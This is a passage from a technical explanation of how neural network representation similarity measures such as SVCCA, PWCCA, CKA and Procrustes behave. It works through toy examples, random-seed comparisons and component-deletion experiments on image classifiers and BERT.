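The threshold keeps only a in both layers, so SVCCA is 1. CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. But a linear probe that recovers s exactly from X fails on Y. Because s is uncorrelated with both neurons in Y, the best linear prediction of s from Y is zero for every input.

| Score | Only s shared: [10a, s] and [10b, s] | Only a shared: [10a, s] and [10a, t] |
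|---|---|---|
| SVCCA, 99% threshold | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Regression R² for X | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| PWCCA, weights from X | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When only s is shared, a CKA of 0.0001 correctly describes the geometry, because distances between inputs depend almost entirely on a in one network and on b in the other. It is misleading only if taken to mean that the networks have learned nothing in common. Mean CCA correctly indicates that one of the two directions is shared in both cases, but not which one. The canonical directions show which one, so a researcher who uses CCA has reason to examine them as well as the score.

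Both examples are extreme by design. They prove that these failures are possible, not that trained networks produce them.

### CKA between a layer and its own truncation

The same effect appears when we compare a layer with a truncated copy of itself. As before, let λᵢ = σᵢ² be proportional to the variance of component i, and let Xₖ be the truncation of X to its top k components. The two matrices have the same singular vectors up to component k, so the singular values of XₖᵀX are λ₁ to λₖ, followed by zeros. Inserting this into the formula for CKA gives

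CKA(X, Xₖ) = (λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (√(λ₁² + … + λₖ²) · √(λ₁² + … + λᵣ²))

= √((λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + … + λᵣ²))

The same substitution in the formula for Procrustes similarity gives

Procrustes similarity(X, Xₖ) = √((λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λᵣ))

This is the square root of the share of variance that truncation retains, whereas CKA depends on the squared variances.

Suppose a layer has 768 components, the width of a common size of language model, and component i has a variance of 1/i.

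| Components kept | Share of variance | Linear CKA with the full layer | Procrustes similarity with the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 41% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 72% | 0.997 | 0.85 |
| 715 | 99% | 0.99997 | 0.995 |

Keeping ten components discards 59% of the variance but lowers CKA by only 0.03. Ding and colleagues similarly found that CKA hardly changed until they had deleted nearly all the components of a language model's layer. The size of the drop depends on how steeply the variances fall from one component to the next. If all 768 components had equal variance, keeping ten would give 0.11 on both measures.

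The mean CCA correlation between the layer and its ten-component version depends on the number of directions we divide by. All ten correlations equal 1, so the mean is 1 if we divide by the truncated version's 10 directions, but 10/768 ≈ 0.013 if we divide by the full layer's 768.

Ding and colleagues generalize this comparison to two layers with the same singular vectors but different singular values, σᵢ and τᵢ. All the CCA scores are then the same as for identical layers, provided no singular value is zero. The squared Procrustes distance is Σ(σᵢ − τᵢ)², while the numerator of CKA is Σσᵢ²τᵢ², which is fourth order in the singular values. Truncation is the special case where τᵢ equals σᵢ up to component k and is zero afterwards. The squared Procrustes distance is then σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ², which is the error in the Eckart–Young theorem.

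Comparing two different networks is closer to replacing components than to deleting them, since the second network has signals of its own where the two disagree. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens when one component, m, is replaced by random noise of the same variance:

CKA ≈ 1 − λₘ² / Σλᵢ²

Procrustes similarity ≈ 1 − λₘ / Σλᵢ

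Replacing a component lowers the similarity score by an amount that is quadratic in the component's variance for CKA and linear for the Procrustes score, also called normalised Bures similarity. In recordings from five experiments with monkeys, the scores followed these formulas closely.

The formulas also hold when several components are replaced, if the replacements are uncorrelated with everything else. Suppose two layers each have 768 components, and the ith component has variance 1/i. If the layers share the top ten components and the other 758 are unrelated, their CKA is 0.94 and their Procrustes similarity is 0.41. If they instead share the 758 small components and the top ten are unrelated, CKA is 0.06, Procrustes similarity is 0.59 and mean CCA is 0.99.

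### Optimising data to score highly

Cloos and colleagues also tested which components a dataset must reproduce to score highly. They started from random numbers with the same dimensions as a set of neural recordings and used gradient descent to adjust the numbers until their similarity to the recordings was close to the maximum. During this process, they measured how well the synthetic data predicted each principal component of the recordings.

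Whichever similarity score the data was optimised to maximise, it acquired the component with the most variance first. Smaller components appeared at moderate scores under angular Procrustes similarity, but only at much higher scores under CKA. The angular score is 1 − (2/π) arccos(Procrustes similarity). The arccosine is very steep near 1, so small losses in similarity there have a larger effect on the angular score. For [10a, s] and [10a, t], the conversion lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.91. Applying the same conversion to CKA lowers 0.9999 only to 0.99.

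Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data whose components had the same variances, and obtained almost the same curves. The order in which components appeared therefore depended mainly on their variances, not on what they encoded.

In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. Even when the synthetic data's CKA with these recordings was close to 1, a classifier decoded which task the monkey was doing less accurately from the synthetic data than from the recordings. This is the [10a, s] and [10a, t] problem with real brain activity as X. Optimising two scores together on the same recordings showed that a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not the reverse.

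The synthetic data did not come from a network that had learned a task, and such networks might never produce a high CKA in this way. Cloos and colleagues also acknowledge that the order in which components appear depends on the optimisation method as well as the similarity measure.

### Thresholds and units

Another weakness of SVCCA is that a small change can move a component across the threshold. In the worked examples, a explains 99.01% of the variance, just over the 99% threshold. With a threshold of 99.5%, SVCCA keeps both components in both layers and equals 0.5 for either pair. The same happens at 99% if the large neuron in each layer has an amplitude of 9.9 instead of 10, because its share of the variance falls to 98.99%.

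The meaning of 99% is also ambiguous. The main text of Raghu and colleagues refers to 99% of the variance, but the formula in their appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. By that formula, a accounts for only 10/11, or about 91%, of the total for X, so both components stay. For the networks that share only s, SVCCA is therefore 0 by the main text's definition and 0.5 by the appendix's.

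The number of retained components can also change greatly with the threshold. For the layer with variances of 1/i, a threshold of 50% keeps 21 of the 768 components, 90% keeps 373 and 99% keeps 715. Tuning the threshold may not help. Kornblith and colleagues tried values from 50% to 99% on a small image classifier, and could not identify the corresponding layers of separately trained copies with any of them.

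The directions of greatest variance depend on how each neuron is scaled. Batch normalisation, a common step in image classifiers, shifts and rescales every neuron separately. These changes do not affect CCA, but Raghu and colleagues found that the SVCCA similarity between activations before and after this step was slightly below 1. They explained that rescaling had changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

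One possible remedy is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before the comparison. In the worked examples, this turns X into [a, s], up to a common factor, and SVCCA, CKA and mean CCA all become 0.5 for both pairs. But the effect depends on how the signals are distributed among the neurons. If we rotate X so that its neurons are (10a + s)/√2 and (10a − s)/√2, both have the same variance. Dividing by the standard deviation then only rescales the whole layer, and a still explains 99.01% of the variance. Standardising neurons therefore makes the comparison depend on rotation, whereas most researchers want scores to be unaffected by rotation.

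### The case for truncation

Raghu and colleagues truncated layers to remove noise. To show how noise can mislead CCA, they describe three hypothetical layers:

- a narrow layer with 50 dimensions;
- a noisy layer with 200 dimensions, 50 of which match the narrow layer perfectly while the other 150 are noise;
- a rich layer with 200 dimensions, 50 of which match the narrow layer perfectly while the other 150 carry other useful signals.

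The narrow layer contains everything useful in the noisy layer but only a quarter of what is in the rich layer. CCA doesn't distinguish these two cases, because it finds 50 perfect correlations in both. If the noise is weak enough and all the signals are equally strong, keeping 99% of the variance reduces the noisy layer to 50 directions and leaves the rich layer with 198.

In this example, however, truncation changes the number of directions but hardly affects the score. SVCCA averages the correlations over the smaller number of directions, which is 50 in both comparisons, so the score is 1 before truncation and at least 0.96 after it. Truncation does improve the score when both layers contain noise. Two noisy layers with the same 50 signals and unrelated noise have an SVCCA of 1 but, given enough inputs, a mean CCA of only 50/200 = 0.25. This depends on the noise being weaker than the signals.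 If the 150 additional signals in the rich layer were as weak as the noise, truncation would remove them too.

"Noise" also means something different in a network than in a brain recording. A recording contains measurement error, and Cloos and colleagues found that removing the smallest components of one recording slightly improved decoding of the monkey's task. An ordinary trained network with fixed weights produces the same activations each time it processes an image, so its small components contain no such error. They can be noise only in the sense that they vary with the random seed or that later layers don't use them. Ding and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation for CCA's behaviour, that random seeds mainly affect unimportant components, but they did not test this separately.

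A stronger argument for truncation is that CCA finds correlations by chance. Suppose X and Y each contain p neurons of independent Gaussian noise for n inputs, with p less than n. Centring leaves n − 1 dimensions in which a neuron's activations can vary, and the neurons of Y span a random p-dimensional subspace of that space. The mean squared canonical correlation is the average squared length of the whitened columns of X after projection onto this subspace. Each of these columns has a length of one, and a random p-dimensional subspace captures on average a share p/(n − 1) of its squared length. Hence

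expected R²(CCA) = p/(n − 1)

If the layers have different widths, p is the larger width. With 512 neurons in each layer and 1,024 inputs, the expected value is 512/1,023, or about 0.5, even though the layers have nothing in common. The largest canonical correlation is 1, because two 512-dimensional subspaces of a 1,023-dimensional space must share at least one direction. With 10,000 inputs, the expected value falls to about 0.05.

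Truncating both layers to 20 components lowers it to 20/1,023 = 0.02 even with 1,024 inputs. Truncation does not depend on Y, which helps here because it cannot select directions just because they happen to correlate with the other layer. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* cites earlier work in random matrix theory showing that CCA needs such a step when there are few samples.

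A 99% variance threshold can still keep most components. If the variance of the i-th component is proportional to 1/i, the threshold keeps 715 of 768 components, and with 1,024 inputs the chance level drops only from 0.75 to 0.70. Truncation protects against chance correlations when it leaves few directions relative to the number of inputs, but removing more directions raises the risk of losing a small signal that both networks share.

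### Choosing directions by what is shared

Several methods use both layers to select directions. Like PCA, they take an SVD, but of a matrix other than X. As before, X̃ and Ỹ are the whitened layers, in which every direction has the same variance.

The most direct way to find shared directions is to take the SVD of the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY, a form of partial least squares. This gives the unit-length weight vectors f and g that maximise the covariance between Xf and Yg. Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so the method favours directions that have high variance and are correlated across the two representations.

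Reduced-rank regression predicts Y from X through at most k directions:

minimise ‖Y − XM‖² over all matrices M of rank k or less

To solve this, let Ŷ = X̃X̃ᵀY be the ordinary regression prediction of Y. The errors Y − Ŷ are perpendicular to everything that X can predict, so

‖Y − XM‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XM‖²

The first term does not depend on M. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the second term is smallest when XM is the rank-k truncation of Ŷ. The method therefore truncates the part of Y that X can predict, rather than X itself. Its directions come from the SVD of X̃ᵀY.

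CCA uses the SVD of X̃ᵀỸ, and canonical ridge regression, the penalised version of CCA, whitens both layers only partly. To compare the methods, we can return to X = [10a, s] and Y = [10b, s] but let a and b have a small positive correlation r. Each method then finds two pairs of directions, one matching s with itself and one matching a with b, and ranks them by their singular values.

| Method | Strength of the s pair | Strength of the a–b pair | s comes first if |
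|---|---|---|---|
| PCA of X alone | 1 | 10 (for a) | Never |
| SVD of the cross-covariance | 1 | 100r | r < 0.01 |
| Reduced-rank regression of Y on X | 1 | 10r | r < 0.1 |
| Canonical ridge, both penalties 1 | 0.5 | 0.99r | r < 0.505 |
| CCA | 1 | r | r < 1 |

Methods lower in the table are better at finding small shared signals, but their results are less reliable when there are few inputs. The cross-covariance method needs no whitening, so tiny components cannot dominate it, but it can miss s with realistic amounts of data. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated signals typically have a correlation of about ±0.03 by chance, and a correlation larger than 0.01 in magnitude is enough to rank the a–b pair first. CKA and Procrustes similarity have the same weakness because their numerators are computed from the same singular values.

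The result of reduced-rank regression depends on the strength of s in Y but not in X, so swapping the two layers can change it. The method can also overfit. If X had 512 neurons and there were 1,024 inputs, a regression would explain about half the variance of an unrelated b by chance, which is 50 units of variance, compared with 1 for s.

CCA ranks s first whatever its size, but in wide layers it also finds chance correlations that are just as strong. Canonical ridge regression reduces this risk by shrinking smaller directions more, without a cutoff. But its singular values are no longer correlations, and they fall towards zero as the penalties grow, so they need rescaling before they can serve as a score. Kornblith and colleagues note that researchers could choose the penalties by cross-validation, but that this would take a lot of computation and make the estimate depend on the number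 of inputs.

Cross-validation can also test the correlations themselves, by fitting the CCA weights on some of the inputs and computing the correlations on the rest. For unrelated layers, the held-out correlations average zero however wide the layers are. But if the fit is poor, the held-out correlations can be low even when both layers contain a shared signal. Suppose we fit two 512-neuron layers on 819 of the 1,024 inputs. After centring, the fitting data span at most 818 dimensions, so at least 206 pairs of directions correlate perfectly, and the fit cannot distinguish the shared signal from these chance matches.

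Cross-validation does not remove a regression score's bias toward large components either. Cloos and colleagues used regression with both a penalty and cross-validation, and for some penalties the synthetic data scored close to 1 even though they encoded the monkeys' task less well than the recordings did.

*Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* keeps PCA but proposes selecting the number of components for each data set together with the number of correlated signals, so the cutoff depends partly on the search for shared signals. PCA still orders the components by variance, however, so keeping a small shared signal requires keeping every larger component too. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) instead look for groups of neurons in two networks that span nearly the same subspace, without ranking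 directions by variance.

All of these methods identify what two layers share, which is not always what a task needs. For X = [10a, s] and Y = [10a, t], they all select a and give no weight to s. Excluding s is correct because Y does not contain it, but a network that has to judge size would still need s. Testing whether X can support that task requires the task's labels, for example to train a linear probe.

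## Tests on networks that differ only in their random seed

To test whether networks share their directions of large variance, researchers usually train one architecture twice on the same data and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. The two networks normally reach almost the same accuracy, so many researchers have expected a good similarity measure to give them a high score. In practice, the score depends on the measure, the layer and what the test compares.

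### How layers settle during training

Raghu and colleagues first tried SVCCA on two seeds of a toy network that took a single number as input and learned four functions of it. The network had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. In the last hidden layer, the most active neurons of the two copies looked unrelated, but the leading pairs of SVCCA directions were almost identical apart from their sign. Some of this agreement is unavoidable because the output layer computes the four functions as weighted sums of the last hidden layer's neurons. If both copies fit the functions well, weighted sums of either copy's neurons closely match the same four functions, so at least four canonical correlations will be close to 1.

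Raghu and colleagues then used SVCCA to follow two image classifiers, a plain convolutional network and a residual network, during training on CIFAR-10. At several points in training, they compared every layer with every layer of the same network once fully trained. Layers close to the input approached their final representations first and later layers followed, except for the very top layers. They concluded that networks broadly converge from the bottom up.

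Part of this pattern is expected from any score based on CCA, for an algebraic reason. Suppose the first layer applies 3 × 3 filters to colour images, so each filter computes a weighted sum of 27 pixel values. If 27 of the filters are linearly independent, the layer's outputs, taken before the nonlinearity, span all 27 dimensions whether the weights are random or trained. These outputs therefore have a mean CCA of 1 between the start and end of training. Truncation weakens this effect because the outputs of random and trained filters may vary most in different directions.

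Morcos and colleagues trained LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, on two standard text collections. Lower layers settled first when measured with PWCCA. The same pattern appeared, less clearly, with cosine and Euclidean distance, which don't have CCA's invariance. In a deeper LSTM, replacing PWCCA with the plain mean of the CCA correlations noticeably changed the results.

Raghu and colleagues turned their observation into a training method called Freeze Training. It freezes the layers one at a time, starting at the input. In a ten-layer network, for example, the third layer stops changing after 30% of training. This saves computation, and over ten runs it appeared to improve accuracy on new images. Lower layers can therefore do without the rest of their training, but they had not necessarily converged when they were frozen, because the layers above could have adapted to a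 layer that was still some way from the state it would have reached with full training.

### What PWCCA found across seeds

Morcos and colleagues compared two groups of five convolutional networks. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random initialisation. One group learned the true CIFAR-10 labels, while the other learned randomly shuffled labels, with the same shuffle for all five networks, and so had to memorise each image. All ten networks reached a training loss near zero.

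In the early layers, the networks were equally similar whichever labels they had learned. In the later layers, networks trained on true labels were clearly more similar to each other than memorising networks were. Two memorising networks were no more alike than a memorising network and one trained on true labels, even though the memorising networks had all learned the same answers. At the output, both groups agreed closely on the training images, but only the networks trained on true labels agreed on test images.

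Even the networks with true labels had PWCCA distances well above zero in their later layers, which Morcos and colleagues took as a sign that the networks had learned quite diverse solutions. Chance correlations cannot explain the remaining similarity. Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's output over all positions in the image, which left at most 512 columns, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If they used all of these images, unrelated layers would have a mean squared correlation of only about 0.01. However, they removed low-variance directions before applying PWCCA, so comparing the two groups provides little information about the smallest components.

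Morcos and colleagues scaled the width of all the layers by factors from 0.25 to 7 and found that wider networks were much more similar across seeds. To keep the comparison fair, they always sampled 128 filters from the final layer, which was all of them in the narrowest network and 128 of 3,584 in the widest. They expected this sampling to make wide networks look less similar, so it should not have produced the trend. Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA, which approached 1 as width increased and levelled off sooner in the early layers.

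Across the networks of different widths, PWCCA distance had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggested that the distance between networks trained from different seeds, measured only on training images, might predict accuracy on new images. But wider networks were both more accurate and more similar to each other, so the correlation could come entirely from width. Testing the suggestion would require networks of the same width whose accuracy varies for other reasons.

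Another experiment compared 200 networks trained with the same architecture but different seeds and learning rates. PWCCA distances in the eighth layer sorted them into five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rates. These clusters were almost identical to the groups found in earlier work, which had sorted the same networks by how well they withstood the deletion of filters and how well they generalised. PWCCA therefore detected differences that also appeared in the networks' behaviour, even though their training loss was similar. This implies that for two networks to be similar, their other training settings have to match as well as their architecture and data.

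### Neuron subspace matching

Wang and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in two networks that carry the same information. Let F be a group of neurons in one network and G a group in the other. For each neuron v, let z be the vector of its activations over all inputs. The two groups form an ε-approximate match if every neuron in F satisfies

distance(z, span of G) ≤ ε‖z‖

and every neuron in G satisfies the same condition with respect to F. The distance is the length of the part of z that no weighted sum of the other group's neurons can reproduce. With centred activations and ε = 0.5, each neuron must therefore have at least 1 − 0.5² = 75% of its variance explained by the other group.

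If two pairs of groups are matches, combining them gives another match, since adding neurons to a group can only improve its predictions. There is therefore a single largest match, which contains all the others. A pruning algorithm finds it:

1. Start with all the neurons in both layers.
2. Remove every neuron in the first layer that the remaining neurons in the second cannot reproduce to within ε.
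3. Do the same for the second layer, using what remains of the first.
4. Repeat until a full round removes nothing.

The algorithm never removes a neuron that belongs to the largest match, because that neuron's partners are still present when the algorithm checks it. The neurons left at the end satisfy the definition of a match, so they must be the largest match. The similarity score is the fraction of the two layers' neurons that remain.

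Wang and colleagues applied the method to VGG networks and ResNets, two common families of image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained five copies of each network and averaged the score over all pairs. The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in those of the deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output. Even in those layers, they found very few matches between individual neurons or small groups of neurons.

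Wang and colleagues did not regard the higher scores at the two ends as evidence of shared learning. Layers near the input receive the same data and apply filters with few parameters, so their outputs lie in a low-dimensional space. Layers near the output must agree because both networks give mostly correct answers. Consistent with this, a VGG network with lower accuracy on ImageNet showed no similarity near the output. Two untrained networks also matched to some extent, which Wang and colleagues attributed to their weights coming from the same random distribution.

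Low scores in the middle layers could mean that the networks learn different things or that subspace matching is a poor measure. Wang and colleagues did not rule out either explanation, and they did not run SVCCA on the same networks, which would have helped to distinguish between them.

Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argued that subspace match is a flawed measure because two networks can produce identical outputs from hidden layers that do not match. His example uses two networks with two hidden neurons each, but the calculation is wrong. With the weights he gives, the first network outputs zero for both inputs and the second does not. The hidden layers also partly match, since the first hidden neuron is the same in both networks.

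The claim itself is correct, as a different example shows. As before, let a, b and s be uncorrelated signals of length one, and take

X = [10a + s, 10a − s] and Y = [10b + s, 10b − s]

If the next layer subtracts the second neuron from the first, both networks output 2s. But Y can reproduce only the s in each neuron of X, which is 1/101 of that neuron's variance. With ε = 0.5, the algorithm removes every neuron, so the score is 0.

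Rotating both layers gives [10a, s] and [10b, s], up to a common factor. The two s neurons now match, and the score rises to 0.5. Subspace matching therefore depends on how a layer distributes its signals among its neurons. A small shared signal doesn't raise the score if every neuron mixes it with something larger, so networks can have a good deal in common and still score near zero.

Johnson also proposed treating two layers as identical if their activations span isomorphic spaces. This criterion is far too weak, because any two spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic. A layer containing only the signal a would count as identical to one containing only the unrelated signal b.

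### The layer-identification test

Kornblith and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require deciding how high a score should be. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. They left out the final output layer, so there were nine candidates and random guessing would succeed 11% of the time.

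They repeated the test on their ten Transformer translation models. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so random guessing succeeds 8% of the time. They recorded the activations at four points within each sublayer, and the last column gives the range over these points.

| Measure | Correct layer, convolutional networks | Correct sublayer, Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
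| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean square | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | Not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |

On the convolutional networks, CKA almost always identified the right layer, while CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA did about as well as guessing or worse. This result was a major argument for CKA. On the Transformers, every measure did far better than chance, and mean-square CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points.

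Layer width explains CCA's failure on the convolutional networks better than its disregard for variance, which should have caused problems on the Transformers too. The Transformer sublayers all have the same width, and Kornblith and colleagues compared them on 75,804 tokens of text. In the convolutional network, if each combination of filter and position counts as a neuron, the first two layers have 16,384 neurons each and the ninth has 64. The chance level of mean-square CCA is the larger width divided by n − 1. With 50,000 images, any layer would therefore score about 0.33 with the first layer by chance, while two copies of the ninth layer would score about 0.001.

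CCA therefore tends to choose wide layers regardless of what they contain. A rule that always chose the same layer would be right one time in nine, or 11.1%, which is also PWCCA's result.

Linear HSIC and linear CKA weight directions in the same way and differ only in that CKA corrects for the overall size of each layer's activations. This correction raises the success rate from 22.2% to 99.3%, which suggests that the weighting of directions only partly explains the results. Without the correction, a layer with large activations can score as the best match for every layer. Identifying layers requires a score that is comparable across layers of different width and scale, and CKA may have done best mainly because it meets this condition.

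### Which directions the seeds share

Kornblith and colleagues also examined individual components. Let uᵢ again be a left singular vector of X and λᵢ the square of its singular value. Multiplying uᵢ by its own network's Gram matrix only changes its length:

XXᵀuᵢ = λᵢuᵢ

If a second seed has the same component at the same strength, multiplying uᵢ by YYᵀ should give almost the same vector. For each component, the experiment measured how much YYᵀ stretched and rotated uᵢ.

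The two matrices had similar effects for the largest components, which were far fewer than the layer's dimensions. In the 64-neuron penultimate layer, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. We would expect this from the toy regression network, since the last layer before the output has to contain the information needed to produce the answers.

When Kornblith and colleagues calculated CKA separately for the images in each class and averaged the results, the values were similar to those for all the images together. The networks must therefore also arrange the images within a class in similar ways, so class labels don't account for all the similarity.

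These results support the view that seeds share their large components. They are much weaker evidence about the small ones, because the method weights components by variance, as CKA does. A small component that both networks share can therefore look unshared if it overlaps slightly with a large one. Suppose Y has one component with a variance of 100 and another with a variance of 1, and uᵢ has a correlation of 0.1 with the large one and 0.995 with the small one. The second network then contains component i almost perfectly. But multiplying by YYᵀ turns the 0.1 into 10 and leaves the 0.995 unchanged, so the result points mainly along the large component and its cosine with uᵢ is only 0.20.

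### Two seeds of BERT

Ding and colleagues tested the measures on a version of BERT, a Transformer language model from 2018, with 12 layers of 768 neurons each. For five pairs of models pretrained with different seeds, they compared every layer with every other layer, both within each model and across the pair, and averaged the results. They then tested whether a layer differed more from the same layer in the other model than from layers at other depths in its own model.

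Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 in one model was further from layer 7 in the other than from any other layer in its own model. Measured by CKA, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance fell between the two, and layers of the same model had to be four or five apart before they differed more than corresponding layers of the two models.

PWCCA's failure here is consistent with its success on the translation models. In the layer-identification test, all the candidate layers belong to the other network, so a difference that the seed adds to every comparison cancels out. Ding and colleagues compared distances between models with distances within a model, so that difference affects their result. PWCCA can therefore rank another network's layers correctly and still give them all large distances.

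The architecture also makes layers of the same model resemble each other. Each sublayer of a Transformer adds its output to its input, so much of layer 7's content carries over to layer 8, including directions of small variance. A second model has no such connection to the first. A score that gives heavy weight to low-variance directions will therefore rate two layers of one model as more alike than the same layer in two models, and this may well be an accurate description of the activations.

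### What the seed tests assume

A seed test treats the two networks as essentially the same and counts any large difference as an error of the measure. If the networks do differ in their smaller components, the test penalises measures that detect this. A score could, for example, compare only the largest principal component of each layer. If that component is the same in every seed and changes with depth, the score would identify every layer correctly and pass the BERT test while ignoring everything else the networks had learned.

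The layer-identification test is harder to pass with an uninformative score, since a measure that rated all layers equally similar would do no better than chance. But layers at the same depth also have the same filter sizes, image resolution and distance from the input, and a measure might match them because of these properties, which don't depend on training. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks had much lower CKA with untrained networks than with each other, so training does affect the score. They did not report CKA's accuracy at identifying layers when both networks are untrained, which would show how much of the 99.3% depends on learning.

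Ding and colleagues tried to justify the assumption by training linear probes on all 12 layers of ten BERT models, 120 layers in total. The probes were trained for two language tasks, judging whether a film review was positive and judging whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. Accuracy varied strongly with depth and only weakly with the seed. They then took the most accurate layer as a reference and checked whether layers further from it according to each measure also differed more from it in accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.91 for CKA, 0.86 and 0.89 for Procrustes distance, and 0.76 and 0.83 for PWCCA.

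This is a reason to prefer measures that respond more to depth than to the seed, at least for predicting probe accuracy. It doesn't establish that networks trained from different seeds have the same representation, because two layers can support equally accurate probes through different directions. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that some variation between seeds does affect accuracy, and they found larger effects on inputs unlike the training data. A high CKA between two networks is therefore good evidence that their largest components agree, while a low PWCCA may reflect either unimportant variation or a difference in what the networks can do.

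The networks in all these experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and are much smaller than current language models. Similarity between seeds rose with width in the image classifiers, so the results may not hold for these larger models.

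## Deleting components and checking what the network can still do

In a deletion experiment, researchers remove some directions from a layer's activations and measure how much worse the network or a linear probe performs. They know exactly what has changed, whereas in a seed test nobody knows how similar the two networks really are. A similarity score that stays high while performance collapses is a poor guide to what the layer can do.

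Some studies leave the later layers unchanged and measure the whole network's accuracy, which shows how much those layers relied on the deleted directions. Others train a new probe on the remaining activations, which shows what a linear classifier can still recover. The results can differ if, for example, a layer carries the size signal s in two neurons but the next layer uses only the first. Deleting the first neuron then sharply reduces the network's accuracy on size, but a new probe can still recover s from the second.

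### Keeping 25 of 512 directions

Raghu and colleagues trained two copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and applied SVCCA to the same layer in both. They projected the layer's output onto the top k SVCCA directions, which removes everything else, and measured the network's accuracy without retraining. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512.

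For comparison, they kept k individual neurons, chosen at random or for their high activations. Both methods needed far more than 25 neurons to reach the same accuracy. Even the 100 neurons most closely related to the top 20 SVCCA directions gave lower accuracy than the directions themselves, so each direction must be spread over several neurons.

The result suggested a way to compress networks. If P is the k × 512 matrix that projects a layer's activations x onto the chosen directions, the next layer can compute (WPᵀ)(Px) instead of Wx. With 512 neurons in both layers and k = 25, this takes 25,600 weights instead of 262,144. In one case, Raghu and colleagues compressed several top layers in succession to 35% of their original size with hardly any effect on performance.

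This experiment does not show whether the directions of largest variance would have been enough. SVCCA removed only the last 1% of the variance, then ranked the remaining directions by their correlation with the second network. Such a ranking can put a small shared signal ahead of a much larger unshared one. Raghu and colleagues compared their directions with sets of neurons, not with the top 25 principal components.

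The task also requires little information from the layer. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and softmax depends only on the differences between the ten outputs, which a linear output layer could compute from nine directions. The 512-neuron layer feeds into further nonlinear layers, which may need more, but 25 directions is still many for a choice among ten classes. Two accurate networks must also share whatever information produces their answers, so SVCCA will tend to give a high rank to the directions that carry it. It is unknown whether the same 25 directions would be enough for a different task, or for the same task on blurred images.

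### The deletion test on BERT

Ding and colleagues chose which directions to delete by variance alone. They deleted the principal components of a layer in a pretrained BERT model one at a time, starting with the lowest-variance component. At each stage they trained a linear probe for the film-review task on the remaining activations. On the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

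A distance of 0.2 means something different for each measure, so comparing them requires a common reference point. Ding and colleagues used the average distance between networks trained from different seeds, and called a deletion detectable once the distance between the full layer and its truncated version exceeded that average.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
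|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |

The probe's accuracy started 30 percentage points above chance and had fallen by 17 points before CKA detected the deletion. We would expect this delay because CKA depends on squared variances. PWCCA detected the deletion much earlier, but the probe had already lost five points by then, so the smaller half of the components contained some information about sentiment.

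The threshold depends on how strongly a measure responds to both the seed and deletion. PWCCA rates networks with different seeds as very dissimilar, which raises its threshold, but it still detected the deletion first. The test also assumes that the difference between networks with different seeds is too small to matter, an assumption Ding and colleagues dropped in their main benchmark.

### Distance and accuracy across many networks

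The benchmark replaces the threshold with the rank correlation that Ding and colleagues also used for BERT layers of different depth. It takes the most accurate layer, A, as the reference and correlates the distance d(A, B) with the accuracy gap |f(A) − f(B)| across layers B, where f is the accuracy of a probe or of the whole network. They chose the most accurate layer because two inaccurate layers can be far apart just from making different mistakes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure orders the layers exactly by their accuracy gaps. Ding and colleagues expected much lower values, since layers can differ in many ways that accuracy does not reflect.

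Apart from the test on the depth of BERT's layers, where PWCCA did worst, the benchmark gave these Spearman correlations:

| What varies | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth, image classifiers | Probe for 100 object classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and depth, image classifiers | Probe for digits in street photographs | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
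| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
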